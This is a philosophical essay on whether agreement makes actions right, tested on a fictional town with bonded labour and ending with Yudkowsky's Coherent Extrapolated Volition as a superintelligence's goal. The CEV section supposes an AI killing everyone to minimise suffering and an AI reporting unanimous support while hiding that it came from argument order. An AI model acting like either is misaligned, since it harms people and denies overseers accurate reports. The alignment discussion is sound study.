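Even if the labourers agreed freely to the code, we would still need to explain why their agreement obliges them to follow it. If the answer is that people ought to keep their agreements, that obligation also needs a source. It might come from an earlier agreement to keep agreements, but the same question arises about that one, and so on without end. If it doesn't come from an agreement, at least one obligation exists that no agreement created. Boghossian's defence of morality by convention doesn't answer this, because people could have all the moral concepts they need to make an agreement and still lack a reason to keep it.

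The best reply is that the reason to keep an agreement need not be moral. Harman's parties already intend to keep the agreement, and someone who intends to do something but doesn't do it is inconsistent. Rationality requires consistency whether or not anyone agrees to it, so the regress stops at the first step. Suppose a householder in the town accepts a rule that neighbours rebuild burnt houses together, but feels lazy when the day comes. He ought to help, because he still intends to keep to the rule.

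However, another householder might calmly drop the intention as soon as his neighbours have rebuilt his house. He is no longer inconsistent, so on this account he has no obligation to help rebuild the next house, though his neighbours will think the rule was meant for people just like him.

Objectivists' explanations also have to end at some point. If someone asks them why we ought to keep agreements, they may have to answer that it is simply true that we ought to. The regress is a special problem only for people who hold that every obligation comes from agreement, because a basic obligation to keep agreements would be an exception to their theory.

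### Whether abolition was progress

Most people believe that societies have sometimes changed their basic standards for the better. Philosophers' favourite example is the abolition of slavery. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* adapts a remark of Abraham Lincoln's to suggest that if abolition isn't moral progress, nothing is. But suppose that accepted standards make actions right, and that those in the United States permitted slavery before the Civil War and forbade it afterwards. Then slavery was right before the war and wrong after it. To call this change an improvement, we seem to need a standard that applied at both times, and objectivists say that only they can provide one.

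Some relativists accept this conclusion. In *Moral progress*, a survey of recent research, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) report that some cultural relativists think it makes no sense to talk about moral progress, because every culture has its own frame of reference and no global frame exists for comparing them. Other relativists have tried to keep the idea of moral progress.

Relativists can start by asking whose standards permitted slavery, since people in a society often disagree about morality. Some people argued against slavery before the Civil War, and the Stanford entry suggests that progress came when people accepted the implications of values they already held. A relativist can call this an improvement because the country's practices came to fit its own fundamental standards better. But not every case of progress clearly follows this pattern. In Harman's imagined society, whose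 agreement contains nothing against slavery, abolition would replace the old standards and could even be a change for the worse by those standards.

Pérez-Navarro (2023), in *Friends with the good*, offers relativists a way to reject the old standards themselves. He makes the truth of a moral claim relative to the context of assessment, which is the situation of the person evaluating the claim rather than the person who made it. Suppose a planter said in 1850 that slavery was permissible. On the actual-agreement view, we would have to judge his claim by what his society accepted then, but on Pérez-Navarro's view we assess it from our own context, where it is false. He argues that we can rationally call a change progress only if we take the earlier claims to be false while remaining open to changing our own minds, and that only this kind of relativism allows both.

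Objectivists will say that they can do both too, since a person can believe that a claim is absolutely false and still admit that he might be mistaken. Many people will also dislike the symmetry in Pérez-Navarro's view. If a later society restored slavery and came to accept it, its members could assess abolition from their own context and truly call it a decline. The view also doesn't help defend the actual-agreement view, because it has assessors judge past actions by their own standards and not by those of the society where people acted.

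Relativists might do better to ask how well a moral code serves its function. Sauer and colleagues describe Philip Kitcher's view that moral norms serve to overcome failures of altruism, so a society makes progress when its norms do this better. Sodoma builds on Velleman's argument that some forms of relativism, including his own, contain a standard of progress, namely how well people can make sense of one another. She treats closing gaps in a community's shared concepts as a typical case of progress. An example from the survey is the concept of sexual harassment, which helped people understand an injustice and explain it to others. But slavery doesn't clearly fail the standard of mutual understanding, since a slave and an owner may understand each other well. Kitcher's standard fits abolition better, because slavery involves a gross failure to respond to other people's needs.

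Philosophers also dispute what caused the change. Michael Huemer argues that without objective moral truths we can't explain why slavery, torture and similar practices declined so recently and so consistently. He suggests that people with greater cognitive ability tend to be less biased and more influential, so less biased moral views spread. Nathan Cofnas and Jeroen Hopster reply that liberal moral views spread because they offer people safety and help societies cooperate and grow richer. If they are right, abolition is no evidence for objective moral truths. But explaining why a change happened doesn't show that it was an improvement, so relativists still need a standard like Kitcher's.

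### Relativists who limit what people can agree to

David Wong's pluralistic relativism holds that more than one morality is true, but that the function of morality limits which ones can be. He presents the view as the best explanation of "moral ambivalence", the experience of losing confidence that we alone are right when we disagree with someone about a moral question but recognise that they are being reasonable.

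Wong thinks that morality serves to promote both social cooperation and individual flourishing, and that facts about human beings limit how a morality can do this. Most people are somewhat self-interested, so a society can cooperate only if its morality includes reciprocity, the returning of good for good in some proportion. People also need a secure identity and the ability to act effectively, which they can develop only in personal settings such as families. A true morality must therefore leave room for personal ties alongside its impersonal demands. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he adds that a morality must be justifiable to the people it governs without relying on falsehoods.

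Many moralities satisfy these constraints, and they often share the same values but rank them differently. One society might put individual rights ahead of the general good, and another might do the reverse. Wong holds that each could have a true morality.

In David Copp's society-centred theory (1995), a moral code is justified for a society only if the society would be rationally required to select it, and an action is wrong only if it is wrong in relation to the justified code of some society. The rational choice depends partly on a society's values, which differ from place to place, but more on its basic needs, which Copp thinks are the same everywhere. Every society needs, for example, to maintain its population and its system of cooperation from one generation to the next. He also thinks that any justified code will promote people's basic needs, including physical survival, self-respect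 and friendship. He therefore expects justified codes to be quite similar. This expectation depends on whether societies share the same needs, and whether those needs matter much more than values in deciding which code is rational.

Philippa Foot reached a similar position from the objectivist side. She thought that the concept of morality limits what could count as a moral code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* describes her related argument that there are limits to what we can intelligibly call good, just as there are limits to what a person can intelligibly be proud of. She also thought that human nature limits what a good life could be, and that some moral judgements are therefore objectively true, such as the judgement that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong. But she held that these limits may leave other disputes open. A judgement could then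 be true by one society's standards and false by another's without being true or false absolutely, as with standards of beauty. Some objectivists think she conceded too much, because a better understanding of human nature might settle the open disputes, or it might be objectively true that both conflicting practices are permissible.

### Whether the limits do the moral work

Suppose that Wong's limits rule out most possible moral codes and leave twelve. Whatever a society accepts, a practice that breaches a limit is wrong, and one that all twelve codes require, such as returning favours, is obligatory. Acceptance matters only where the twelve codes differ, so agreement seems only to settle which permissible option a society follows, as custom determines which side of the road people drive on.

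An objectivist can say much the same. *All Together Now*, a paper on the duties that come with social roles, compares these duties to laws. People need some system of social institutions, and a rule within that system normally binds them unless it violates an overriding moral consideration. If custom expects children to look after their elderly parents, they have a duty to do so, but a custom of binding daughters' feet creates no duty. The duty not to murder doesn't depend on custom. On this account, convention determines much of everyday morality, but other moral considerations explain why conventions bind people and when they don't.

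Wong could reply that ranking rights against the general good is far more serious than choosing a side of the road. Each society may think that the other has gone wrong, and if Wong is right, no further moral principle could settle the dispute. He could add that his limits aren't moral principles, because they follow from what morality is for, just as the need for a knife to be sharp follows from what knives are for.

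But a blunt knife is a bad knife, and using one isn't morally wrong. If the town's code fails to promote cooperation and flourishing, the 900 could admit that it is a bad code in this sense and still ask why following it is wrong. Wong could answer that people ought to promote one another's flourishing, but that looks like a moral principle that holds in every society.

The function of morality would be a poor guide to what is right if it did not include individual flourishing. Williams, in *Interlude*, attacks a crude relativism on which "right" means "right for a given society", in a functionalist sense. If that meant only whatever keeps a society going, bonded labour would be right for the town as long as it kept the town going. Wong avoids this result by including flourishing, but flourishing is also the part of his account that looks most like a moral ideal. We can probably use the limits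 to condemn the 900 only if the limits have moral authority of their own, and to that extent Wong's theory is objectivist.

### Bonded labour under Wong and Copp

Wong's limits are broad, so his verdict on the town depends on the terms of the labour. Suppose a labourer owes 200 coins at 10 per cent interest, and the town credits him with 15 coins for a year's work. Interest adds 20 coins in the first year, so he ends it owing 205. The debt keeps growing, and he will never be free. A lifetime of labour is hardly a proportional return for the loan, so the arrangement seems to violate reciprocity. If the town credited him with 50 coins a year, he would clear the debt in the sixth year, and reciprocity might allow it.

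On the harsh terms, the 900 are wrong even if all of them accept the practice. Acceptance by the 100 wouldn't make it right, especially if they accepted it because they falsely believed they were naturally unfit for anything else. On the milder terms, the limits might leave the question to the town's own ranking of values, but the town has no single ranking, because the 900 put repayment ahead of liberty and the 100 don't. The Stanford entry notes that the usual problems for relativism can return where the objective limits don't settle a question, and the dissenter's problem returns here. Wong can partly answer it because he expects any adequate morality to include a commitment to non-coercive relations, which is hard to reconcile with holding the labourers by force, even for six years.

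Copp would ask which code the town would be rationally required to choose. A code that binds a tenth of the people against their will does a poor job of promoting their self-respect. It also gives them a reason to run away or rebel, which threatens the system of cooperation the town needs. The 900's attachment to the practice counts for less, because Copp gives more weight to needs than to values.

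However, a few guards might keep the practice going for centuries with no risk of revolt. The town could then maintain its population and cooperation while the 100 lacked self-respect. Copp would have to explain why the town as a whole, not just the 100, would have a reason to choose a different code.

If Copp can explain this, the 900 are wrong, and it would make little difference if the 100 came to accept bonded labour, since their basic needs would stay the same. The justified code could even be one that none of the 1,000 people now accepts. Copp calls his theory a form of relativism, but it makes right and wrong depend on what a society would have reason to choose, whatever its members have agreed to.

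## Agreement under ideal conditions

Like Copp's theory, ideal-agreement views allow a whole society to be mistaken about morality. Most of them fit one formula:

> An act is right if and only if the people in group G would accept it under conditions C.

Some philosophers ask whether people would accept the act itself, and others whether they would accept a principle that permits it. If G is the town's large majority and C is the way things are, the formula gives the actual-agreement view. Other choices of G and C give other theories, and sometimes the opposite verdict. Suppose the 900 approve of bonded labour only because they believe the labourers live comfortably. If C includes knowing how the labourers live, the practice is wrong. If the 900 would instead approve even with that knowledge, the practice is right as long as G contains only them. It may still be wrong if G also contains the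 100 and everyone in G must accept it.

An objectivist could accept this formula too, so the ideal-agreement view must also claim that acceptance under C is what makes a moral claim true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains that Christine Korsgaard uses "procedural realism" for the view that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. "Substantive realism" is the view that the procedures are correct because they track independent moral facts.

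### Correcting a society's mistakes

Nick Bostrom's draft paper *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022) stays close to actual conditions. He thinks norms develop as people learn what will make others angry, and as groups agree, often implicitly, on what to punish. Powerful and prestigious people have more say in this. Bostrom identifies a society's moral norms with the rules that would describe its members' reactions if those reactions were "slightly idealized", or extrapolated a short distance. He uses reactions rather than the rules people would state because people can misdescribe their own standards, and he idealizes the reactions because some blame rests on mistakes.

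Suppose the 900 condemn a labourer for leaving because they believe he still owes 40 coins. He has paid in full, but a clerk miscopied a figure. Showing them the ledger would end the condemnation, so he broke no norm.

Bostrom gives two reasons for idealizing this far. First, the corrected pattern is simpler than the actual one, which makes it more useful for predicting how people will react. Second, people who face blame can often defend themselves by pointing out a factual error or an inconsistency, but they can't usually get their accusers to become far more intelligent and reflect for a million years. If nothing less would change the accusers' minds, the person still gets blamed.

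Bostrom considers a dissenter whose religious beliefs differ from her community's. She is right if a short extrapolation would lead the community to her view, but there may be no fact about who is right if the extrapolation would split the community into two roughly equal factions. Ada, the dissenter among the 900, could again be right about inherited bonds, but she would be mistaken about liberty if the other 899 still disagreed after checking the facts and hearing her arguments.

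Bostrom also worries that if powerful people have more influence over norms, and norms determine moral truth, his view may come too close to letting the strong do as they like. He replies that norms protecting the weak can still arise. One faction of an elite might offer such norms to the wider population to win its support against another faction, or altruistic people might use their influence to promote them. He adds that "wrong" might refer rigidly to our own standard even when we talk about a society that accepts "might makes right". However, the first reply shows only that the weak might happen to be protected. If no faction ever needed the support of the 100, the town might have no norm that protected them.

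Bostrom also suggests a "higher morality". Communities lie within larger communities that can have norms of their own, as a profession lies within a society and a society within humanity. At the top there might be what he calls the cosmic host, the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, which might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences or a god. They would probably understand far more than we do, so their norms could reflect a much longer extrapolation than ours, one they may already have carried out. Ada could then be right by higher morality although her town would never agree with her. In another draft, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that we may have both moral and prudential reason to create a superintelligence that conforms to such norms.

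Bostrom presents all this as conjecture, and it is unclear why the norms of more powerful beings would have more moral authority. He compares us to a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior manager. The worker should pay attention to what the senior manager wants, because it affects how the junior manager will treat him. This is good advice for avoiding trouble. If a cosmic host approved of bonded labour, the 100 would similarly have a reason to be careful, but it isn't obvious that they would be obliged to stay. If the host's norms deserved respect because the host was wise, its power would be irrelevant. Philosophers who prefer fuller idealizations usually try to remove the influence of power altogether.

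### Four fuller idealizations

Roderick Firth's version, published in 1952, makes G a single imaginary person. His ideal observer knows every non-ethical fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once, including how everyone affected feels. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal human being. An act is right if any such observer would approve of it. Firth excluded ethical facts from the observer's knowledge because the definition would otherwise be circular. In the town, the observer would have no money at stake and would imagine a labourer's day as vividly as a creditor's. As Kawall emphasises, such theories hold that the observer's approval makes the act right, not that the observer is an expert at spotting rightness.

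It's hard to know how an observer so unlike us would react. Two observers with all the facts might also rank repayment and liberty differently, since Firth's conditions leave them normal human beings in other respects. If so, ideal observers would neither all approve of the practice nor all disapprove of it.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagines people choosing principles for their society's basic institutions behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about human life but not their own class, talents, or ideas about how to live, so nobody can favour creditors because he is one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* points out, Rawls was concerned with justice, not morality as a whole, so many readers see his theory as a restricted form of constructivism.

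The verdict reached behind the veil also depends on how people should choose there. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people with bonded labour, 900 are free and have lives worth 11, while 100 are labourers and have lives worth 2. In a town without bonded labour, everyone's life is worth 10. Someone who thinks he is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 people can expect 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 2 = 10.1 with bonded labour and 10 without it, so he would narrowly prefer bonded labour. The economist John Harsanyi thought that impartial people should reason this way. Rawls denied that people behind the veil could rely on such probabilities. He thought they would protect themselves against the worst outcome, and so prefer a guaranteed 10 to the risk of 2.

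Jürgen Habermas lets the people seeking agreement know who they are. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it and its foreseeable effects on everyone's interests in a free discussion. Anyone able to speak may take part, question any claim and express any need, and no one may use force or threats to stop them. Consent obtained by manipulation does not count. If the town held an assembly while guards patrolled the road, a unanimous vote for bonded labour would not show that the norm was valid, because a labourer might have been afraid to object. Habermas hoped that real discussions could come close to these conditions, whereas nobody can become Firth's observer.

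In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles for regulating behaviour that no one could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He asks what people could reasonably reject rather than what they would accept because a very self-sacrificing person might accept a principle that treated him terribly.

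### Scanlon's test in the town

We can apply the test to bonded labour as follows:

1. State the principle that would permit the practice. In the town, it is that creditors may force people who can't repay a debt to work for them until it is cleared.
2. Find the strongest objection to that principle. A labourer can't choose where he lives or whom he works for, and on the harsh terms described earlier, where interest outruns his earnings, he will never be free.
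3. Find the strongest objection to a principle that forbids the practice. A creditor would lose one way of recovering his money, and some people might find it harder to borrow.
4. Compare the objections one person at a time. Scanlon doesn't let people add their objections together, so 900 people who would each lose a few coins do not have a stronger objection than one of them would alone.
5. Look for alternatives. If creditors could take a share of a debtor's wages instead, their objection to a ban would be weaker still.

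A labourer can therefore reasonably reject any principle that permits the practice, while the 900 can't reasonably reject a ban, so the 900 are wrong. The practice would still be wrong if the 100 came to accept it, because a labourer who has learned to expect nothing better has a good objection even if he never makes it. Their consent might matter if it changed the practice itself. For example, a principle that let people sign up for a year's service and leave when they liked would impose a much smaller burden.

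The fourth step is controversial. It prevents the majority from outvoting the labourers by adding up small gains, but it seems to imply that one person's burden could outweigh slightly smaller burdens on thousands of people. Many critics think the number of people affected sometimes matters.

### Whether a hypothetical agreement binds anyone

Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract. Suppose you didn't know what your painting was worth on Monday and would have sold it for $100, but nobody made an offer. On Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. Nobody can make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday. Similarly, one of the 900 could say that he never stood behind a veil of ignorance and never promised to follow the principles he would have chosen there.

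Harman has a similar doubt about agreement under ideal conditions, since a person may not intend to do what he would have agreed to in other circumstances. But Harman's own theory also idealizes a little, because it sets aside ignorance of the facts and unfinished reasoning.

Defenders of hypothetical agreement can reply that their argument never relied on a promise. The veil shows which principles people would choose if they couldn't favour themselves, which is a reason to think those principles are fair. Dworkin drew much the same conclusion and suggested that Rawls's theory rests on a right to equal concern and respect. This reply answers the owner who says he never promised anything. But if people ought to follow the principles because they are fair, the hypothetical agreement looks more like evidence that the principles are right than like what makes them right.

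### Why idealize?

David Enoch raises this objection to all such theories in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We replace a watch's battery because we want the watch to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and we would have no such reason to replace the battery. Similarly, it makes sense to consult informed and impartial people if they are better at detecting what is right. But if people's acceptance makes things right, it is unclear why we shouldn't go by what they actually accept.

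Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes several answers that Enoch rejects. One is that idealization gives more plausible verdicts. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but he thinks many different theories could be made to give the same verdicts, so a good theory needs some other support. Another is that we ordinarily trust people's judgements more when they are well informed. Enoch thinks we do this because we believe, perhaps wrongly, that such people are tracking an independent truth. He concedes that theorists who want to revise our ordinary idea of value, and not merely analyse it, are in a better position. Sobel observes that many prominent defenders of idealization see their theories as revisions of this kind.

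Sobel also offers his own answer, which concerns what is good for a person rather than what is morally right. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. She wants the marriage she imagines, and accurate information would make her desire a response to the real one. We can explain why she needs this information by assuming only that there is a fact about what the marriage would be like, not that there is already a fact about whether it would be good for her.

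Sobel's answer seems to meet Enoch's objection where people lack information, and it can be extended to the town. If the 900 approve of bonded labour because they believe the labourers are comfortable, they don't approve of the practice as it really is. But the answer doesn't explain why the people in G should be impartial. A creditor who knows exactly what bondage is like may favour it because it makes him rich, and he has made no factual mistake. Rawls's veil even takes information away from people, so a reason for giving them more can't justify it. The natural reason for the veil is that people shouldn't tailor principles to suit themselves, and that is a moral reason.

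Complete information may also be impossible. Sobel points out that nobody could know from experience what all their possible first kisses would be like, because after one, the rest would no longer be first kisses. Similarly, someone who has lived in freedom might never learn exactly what bondage is like for a person born into it. The idea of Firth's observer, who can imagine everything, may therefore be incoherent.

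Bostrom and Habermas can each give a reason for their conditions. Bostrom's short extrapolation helps people predict blame and defend themselves against it. This explains why someone would want to know what corrected blame would be like, but it doesn't explain why corrected blame would make an act wrong. Habermas argues that anyone who seriously tries to convince others already assumes that nobody should be silenced by force. If he is right, his conditions come from the practice of arguing and are not arbitrary. An owner who never tries to convince the labourers of anything could still ask why those conditions apply to him.

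Enoch maintained his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel. The objection is still a serious problem for appeals to ideal agreement about morality. Theorists have a good reason to correct factual mistakes, but they need moral premises to justify impartiality, and the case for condemning the 900 depends largely on impartiality.

### Whether "reasonable" is already a moral word

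Scanlon faces a related charge of circularity. If a labourer's objection is reasonable because bonded labour is wrong, we can't explain why it is wrong by saying his objection is reasonable. But if "reasonable" just meant "in one's own interest", the 900 could reasonably reject a ban, because it would cost them money.

Scanlon avoids direct circularity by letting people object for reasons that don't mention right and wrong. A labourer can object that he is exhausted, that he sees little of his family, or that someone else controls his life. But if the loss of control is bad enough to make his objection decisive, it seems bad enough to make the practice wrong without any test. In *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*, Suikkanen (2005) defends Scanlon against this objection, on which we already have sufficient reasons not to do the acts that the principles forbid. He also defends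 him against the separate objection that he must assume prior moral facts to explain which principles people can reasonably reject.

A serious burden doesn't always make an act wrong, which is one reason to resist the redundancy charge. A debtor who must pay from his wages also has an objection, and it may be serious if he is poor. But whether anyone wrongs him by collecting the money depends on what the creditor and others could say against a rule that let him off. We need the test to compare their objections with his. *The Structural Competence of Contractualism* bases a reply on the ideal of being able to justify one's actions to other people, which helps explain why the labourer has a complaint against the owner in particular, and not merely a bad life.

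The test is therefore useful, and it is less circular than it first looks. But someone has to judge that a lifetime in bondage is a stronger objection than the loss of some money, and this judgement doesn't come from the agreement. The test also assumes that a labourer's objection counts as much as a creditor's, which the 900 may deny. An objectivist could accept Scanlon's whole procedure and regard these assumptions as moral truths that hold whether or not anyone agrees.

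### Street and different starting points

Sharon Street thinks that theories like Rawls's and Scanlon's take some values for granted, so they explain only part of morality. She wants a theory that takes none for granted on everyone's behalf. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, rejects the usual definition of constructivism in terms of a procedure and instead defines it in terms of a "practical standpoint", the point of view of someone who already values some things. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes her 2008 definition, on which, roughly, a person has a reason to do something if her judgement that she does survives scrutiny in the light of all her other judgements about reasons.

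In the formula, G is one person and C is scrutiny by that person's own values. This gives Street a simple answer to Enoch, because the standard for correcting a person's judgement comes from that person's other judgements. An owner might think he has reason to keep a man in bondage for a debt the man's father owed, but believe more firmly that nobody should suffer for another person's fault. If his judgement about the debt can't withstand scrutiny by the firmer one, he has no such reason, even if he now thinks he does.

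Korsgaard tries to derive moral obligations from a person's own standpoint. She argues that when we pursue goals because we have chosen them, we treat our own capacity to choose as valuable, and that consistency requires us to value the same capacity in everyone else. On her view, a Mafioso who ignores other people's humanity fails by a standard he can't escape as a rational agent. Street denies that valuing something commits a person to any particular moral conclusion. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty, could have reason to torture people for fun if all his values supported it, but she replies that such a person would be very unlike any real human being.

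This is a reasonable defence if we are worried about Caligula. The town is a harder case, because the values of the 900 don't have to be bizarre. An owner might care about his family, his promises and the repayment of debts, and sincerely rank all of these above the liberty of people who borrowed money. If no amount of reflection on his values would change that ranking, Street's theory implies that he may have good reason to keep his labourers. A labourer with different values may have equally good reason to escape, and neither has to be mistaken.

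*On the limits of idealized values*, an essay by someone who had tentatively accepted a view of this kind, raises the further possibility that what an idealized version of a person would value is indeterminate, because there are many ways to idealize someone. An owner who heard about the labourers' lives before studying the town's accounts might settle on different values than if he had heard about them afterwards. His present values may not determine which order is better, so even one starting point could lead to several answers. Coherent extrapolated volition has to deal with this possibility for every human being at once.

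## Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and had reflected further. He wanted a goal that would still turn out well if the AI's builders were badly wrong about morality.

Yudkowsky used hypothetical agreement to decide what an AI should do, whereas philosophers who hold an ideal-agreement view use it to explain what makes actions right. Four years later, he published a theory of what "right" means, in which agreement has a much smaller role.

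Giving the AI a set of good moral principles could be dangerous. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a genie that will enforce one set of principles throughout the universe, literally and for ever. A machine with that much power, whose only aim was to minimise human suffering, could do so by painlessly killing everyone. They doubt that philosophers have found any theory that would be safe to enforce in this way. Yudkowsky had similarly argued that people care about hundreds of things, and that an AI following a list of ten commandments would disregard all the others.

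### How the procedure works

Yudkowsky's first example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would choose after a change like this, and some of the changes Yudkowsky has in mind are much larger.

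The AI would start from everyone alive, which meant about six billion people in 2004. It would model each person's mind in as much detail as it needed, and predict how their wishes would develop if four things were true:

- They knew more. Fred would learn where the diamond is, and the owners would learn how the labourers live.
- They thought faster, which Yudkowsky also takes to cover thinking better. Someone who would find a simpler plan after another week's thought would get the benefit of that week.
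- They were more like the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes one day to hate nobody. The AI would not count his wish to kill Steve.
- They "had grown up farther together". People change one another's minds, so the AI would predict how they would develop in company, not alone in a padded cell.

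People also have a say in how the AI extrapolates their wishes. If Fred wouldn't want a particular desire to affect the result, the AI should leave it out.

The AI then looks for wishes that many of these extrapolated people share and few strongly oppose. It gives less weight to a wish if it is hard to predict, if it conflicts with the person's other wishes, or if the person as they are now could hardly understand it. Yudkowsky calls these problems spread, muddle and distance. The AI considers the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a mild, confused preference of 60 per cent. If the 900 cared little about keeping their labourers, and the 100 cared a great deal about being free, the 100 could prevail.

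The AI would also need more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent something. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That chance may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

Where people's wishes diverge, or depend on decisions that humanity hasn't made yet, the AI should leave the options open. If the results are too chaotic to use, it should shut down safely and visibly. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense, and thinks it would be a serious mistake to make the AI produce an answer anyway.

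In a note in the same paper, he explains that he had already come to see the rules about degrees of agreement as optional, because they might make it too hard for people to replace the procedure with a better one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents a later, simpler version, in which the AI does what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, and had better self-knowledge and self-control, to the extent that most of them would want the same things. For instance, nearly everyone might prefer not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings.

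### A starting point for an AI

Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", meaning the procedure the AI runs first. Its most important output might be a different procedure. If people's extrapolated wishes favoured a constitution, a new kind of AI or no AI at all, CEV would give way to that.

Yudkowsky wants a replaceable starting point partly because people once thought slavery was normal, and we may be making mistakes that will look just as bad later. He also thinks the programmers have no special right to choose humanity's future. To decide what the programmers should do, he imagines that members of al-Qaeda are building a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible error, and asks what advice he could give them. They would ignore advice to follow his values, just as he would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. But each side might accept the advice to distrust its present opinions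 and extrapolate everyone's volition. He concludes that he should take that advice himself.

This is a reason for choosing CEV when people disagree about morality, but it doesn't imply that whatever CEV recommends is right. Yudkowsky says explicitly that "a CEV has no moral authority", and that he would have no obligation to change his mind if it did something he disagreed with. He also says he would refuse to help with certain things even if people's extrapolated wishes agreed on them.

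Christian Rovner, one of Yudkowsky's readers, worried about minorities. Yudkowsky had written that if 80 per cent of humanity formed one bloc after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He admitted this was a real possibility but refused to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure. If he chose ten rights, he expected to get at least three wrong, and he thought imposing his own list would be a way of taking over the world.

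Yudkowsky considers a safeguard called the Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off. If the 900 still firmly favoured bonded labour after extrapolation, the Last Judge might be the labourers' only protection. But a judge who rejected the outcome because it was unjust to the 100 would be relying on a moral standard that didn't come from the agreement. Yudkowsky can allow this because he never claimed that the agreement made the outcome right, but someone who defined rightness as whatever CEV produces couldn't.

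### When the order of arguments matters

Yudkowsky points out that Fred might need years of education before he could say how an AI should work, and that different possible future versions of Fred would probably build different AIs. People can diverge like this even when they end up with exactly the same information.

Three people from the town, Mara, Nils and Oren, are considering whether to end bonded labour. A positive score means a person favours ending it, and a negative score means they favour keeping it. Mara starts at +3, Nils at +1 and Oren, who has no opinion, at 0. They will hear two arguments. The first describes how the labourers live and moves a listener 4 points towards ending the practice. The second is that without bonds nobody will lend to the poor, so some families will go hungry after a bad harvest. It moves a listener 4 points the other way. However, all three give only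 half weight to an argument against the side they currently favour, so it moves them 2 points.

If Oren hears the argument about the labourers first, he goes from 0 to +4, and then comes back only to +2 after hearing the one about lending. If he hears about lending first, he goes to −4, and then comes back only to −2 after hearing about the labourers.

| | Start | Labourers' lives, then lending | Lending, then labourers' lives |
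|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | +3 | +5 | +5 |
| Nils | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| Oren | 0 | +2 | −2 |

In the first order, all three end up wanting to abolish bonded labour, but in the second, Oren ends up wanting to keep it. He knows the same things in both cases, so instructing the AI to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more doesn't determine which of his two conclusions it should follow.

A defender of CEV can reply that the three are biased. Oren presumably wishes he gave both sides a fair hearing, and the AI is supposed to take that wish into account. If everyone gave both arguments full weight, the arguments would cancel out, and the scores would return to +3, +1 and 0 in either order. The AI would then have a stable answer, but support for abolition would no longer be unanimous, because Oren would have no opinion.

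Not every effect of order is a bias. If Oren hears about the labourers first, he may come to see debt as a question of liberty and look for ways to help the poor borrow without bonds. If he hears about hungry families first, he may see the labourers' hardship as the price of feeding people. Neither view is clearly a mistake. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* raises this worry about a single person, and in CEV it arises for billions of people who also influence one another.

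Yudkowsky would have the AI consider a range of possible outcomes and avoid acting where they differ too much. He would also let it try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no agreement, but not search through every possible method. This restriction is sensible because an AI with enough methods could probably find one that made almost any group agree. Even with only two orders available, an AI in the town that stopped at the first because it produced agreement would report that everyone wanted abolition, without revealing that Oren's support depended on what he had heard first.

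In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggested another way to deal with the problem. An AI could simulate many versions of a person, starting at different times and developing along different paths, and let them vote and trade with one another in a kind of parliament. With one version for each order, both Maras and both Nilses would vote for abolition, while the two Orens would vote on opposite sides, and the AI would not have to treat either Oren as the real one. Sobel objected that nobody could know from experience what several incompatible lives would be like. A parliament helps with this too, because different members could live different lives. But someone still has to decide which versions get seats. If there were three ways to begin with the argument about lending and only one to begin with the labourers, Oren's delegation might vote three to one to keep the practice.

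### Objectivism, or relativism about a species

A whole society can be wrong by the standard of its extrapolated wishes, as it can on ideal-agreement views. But the AI starts from human minds, and it might get a different result if it started from another species. This makes it hard to say whether the underlying view of morality is objectivist or relativist.

In *The Meaning of Right*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky argues that "right" stands for an enormous calculation that takes into account whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and many other things. It also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, so nobody knows the whole of it. But the calculation stays the same even if our values change. If someone slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, killing people would still be wrong, and he would merely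 have stopped acting on what is right. This reading of "right" is rigid, like the one Bostrom suggests for "wrong", because the word keeps referring to the standard its speakers have now.

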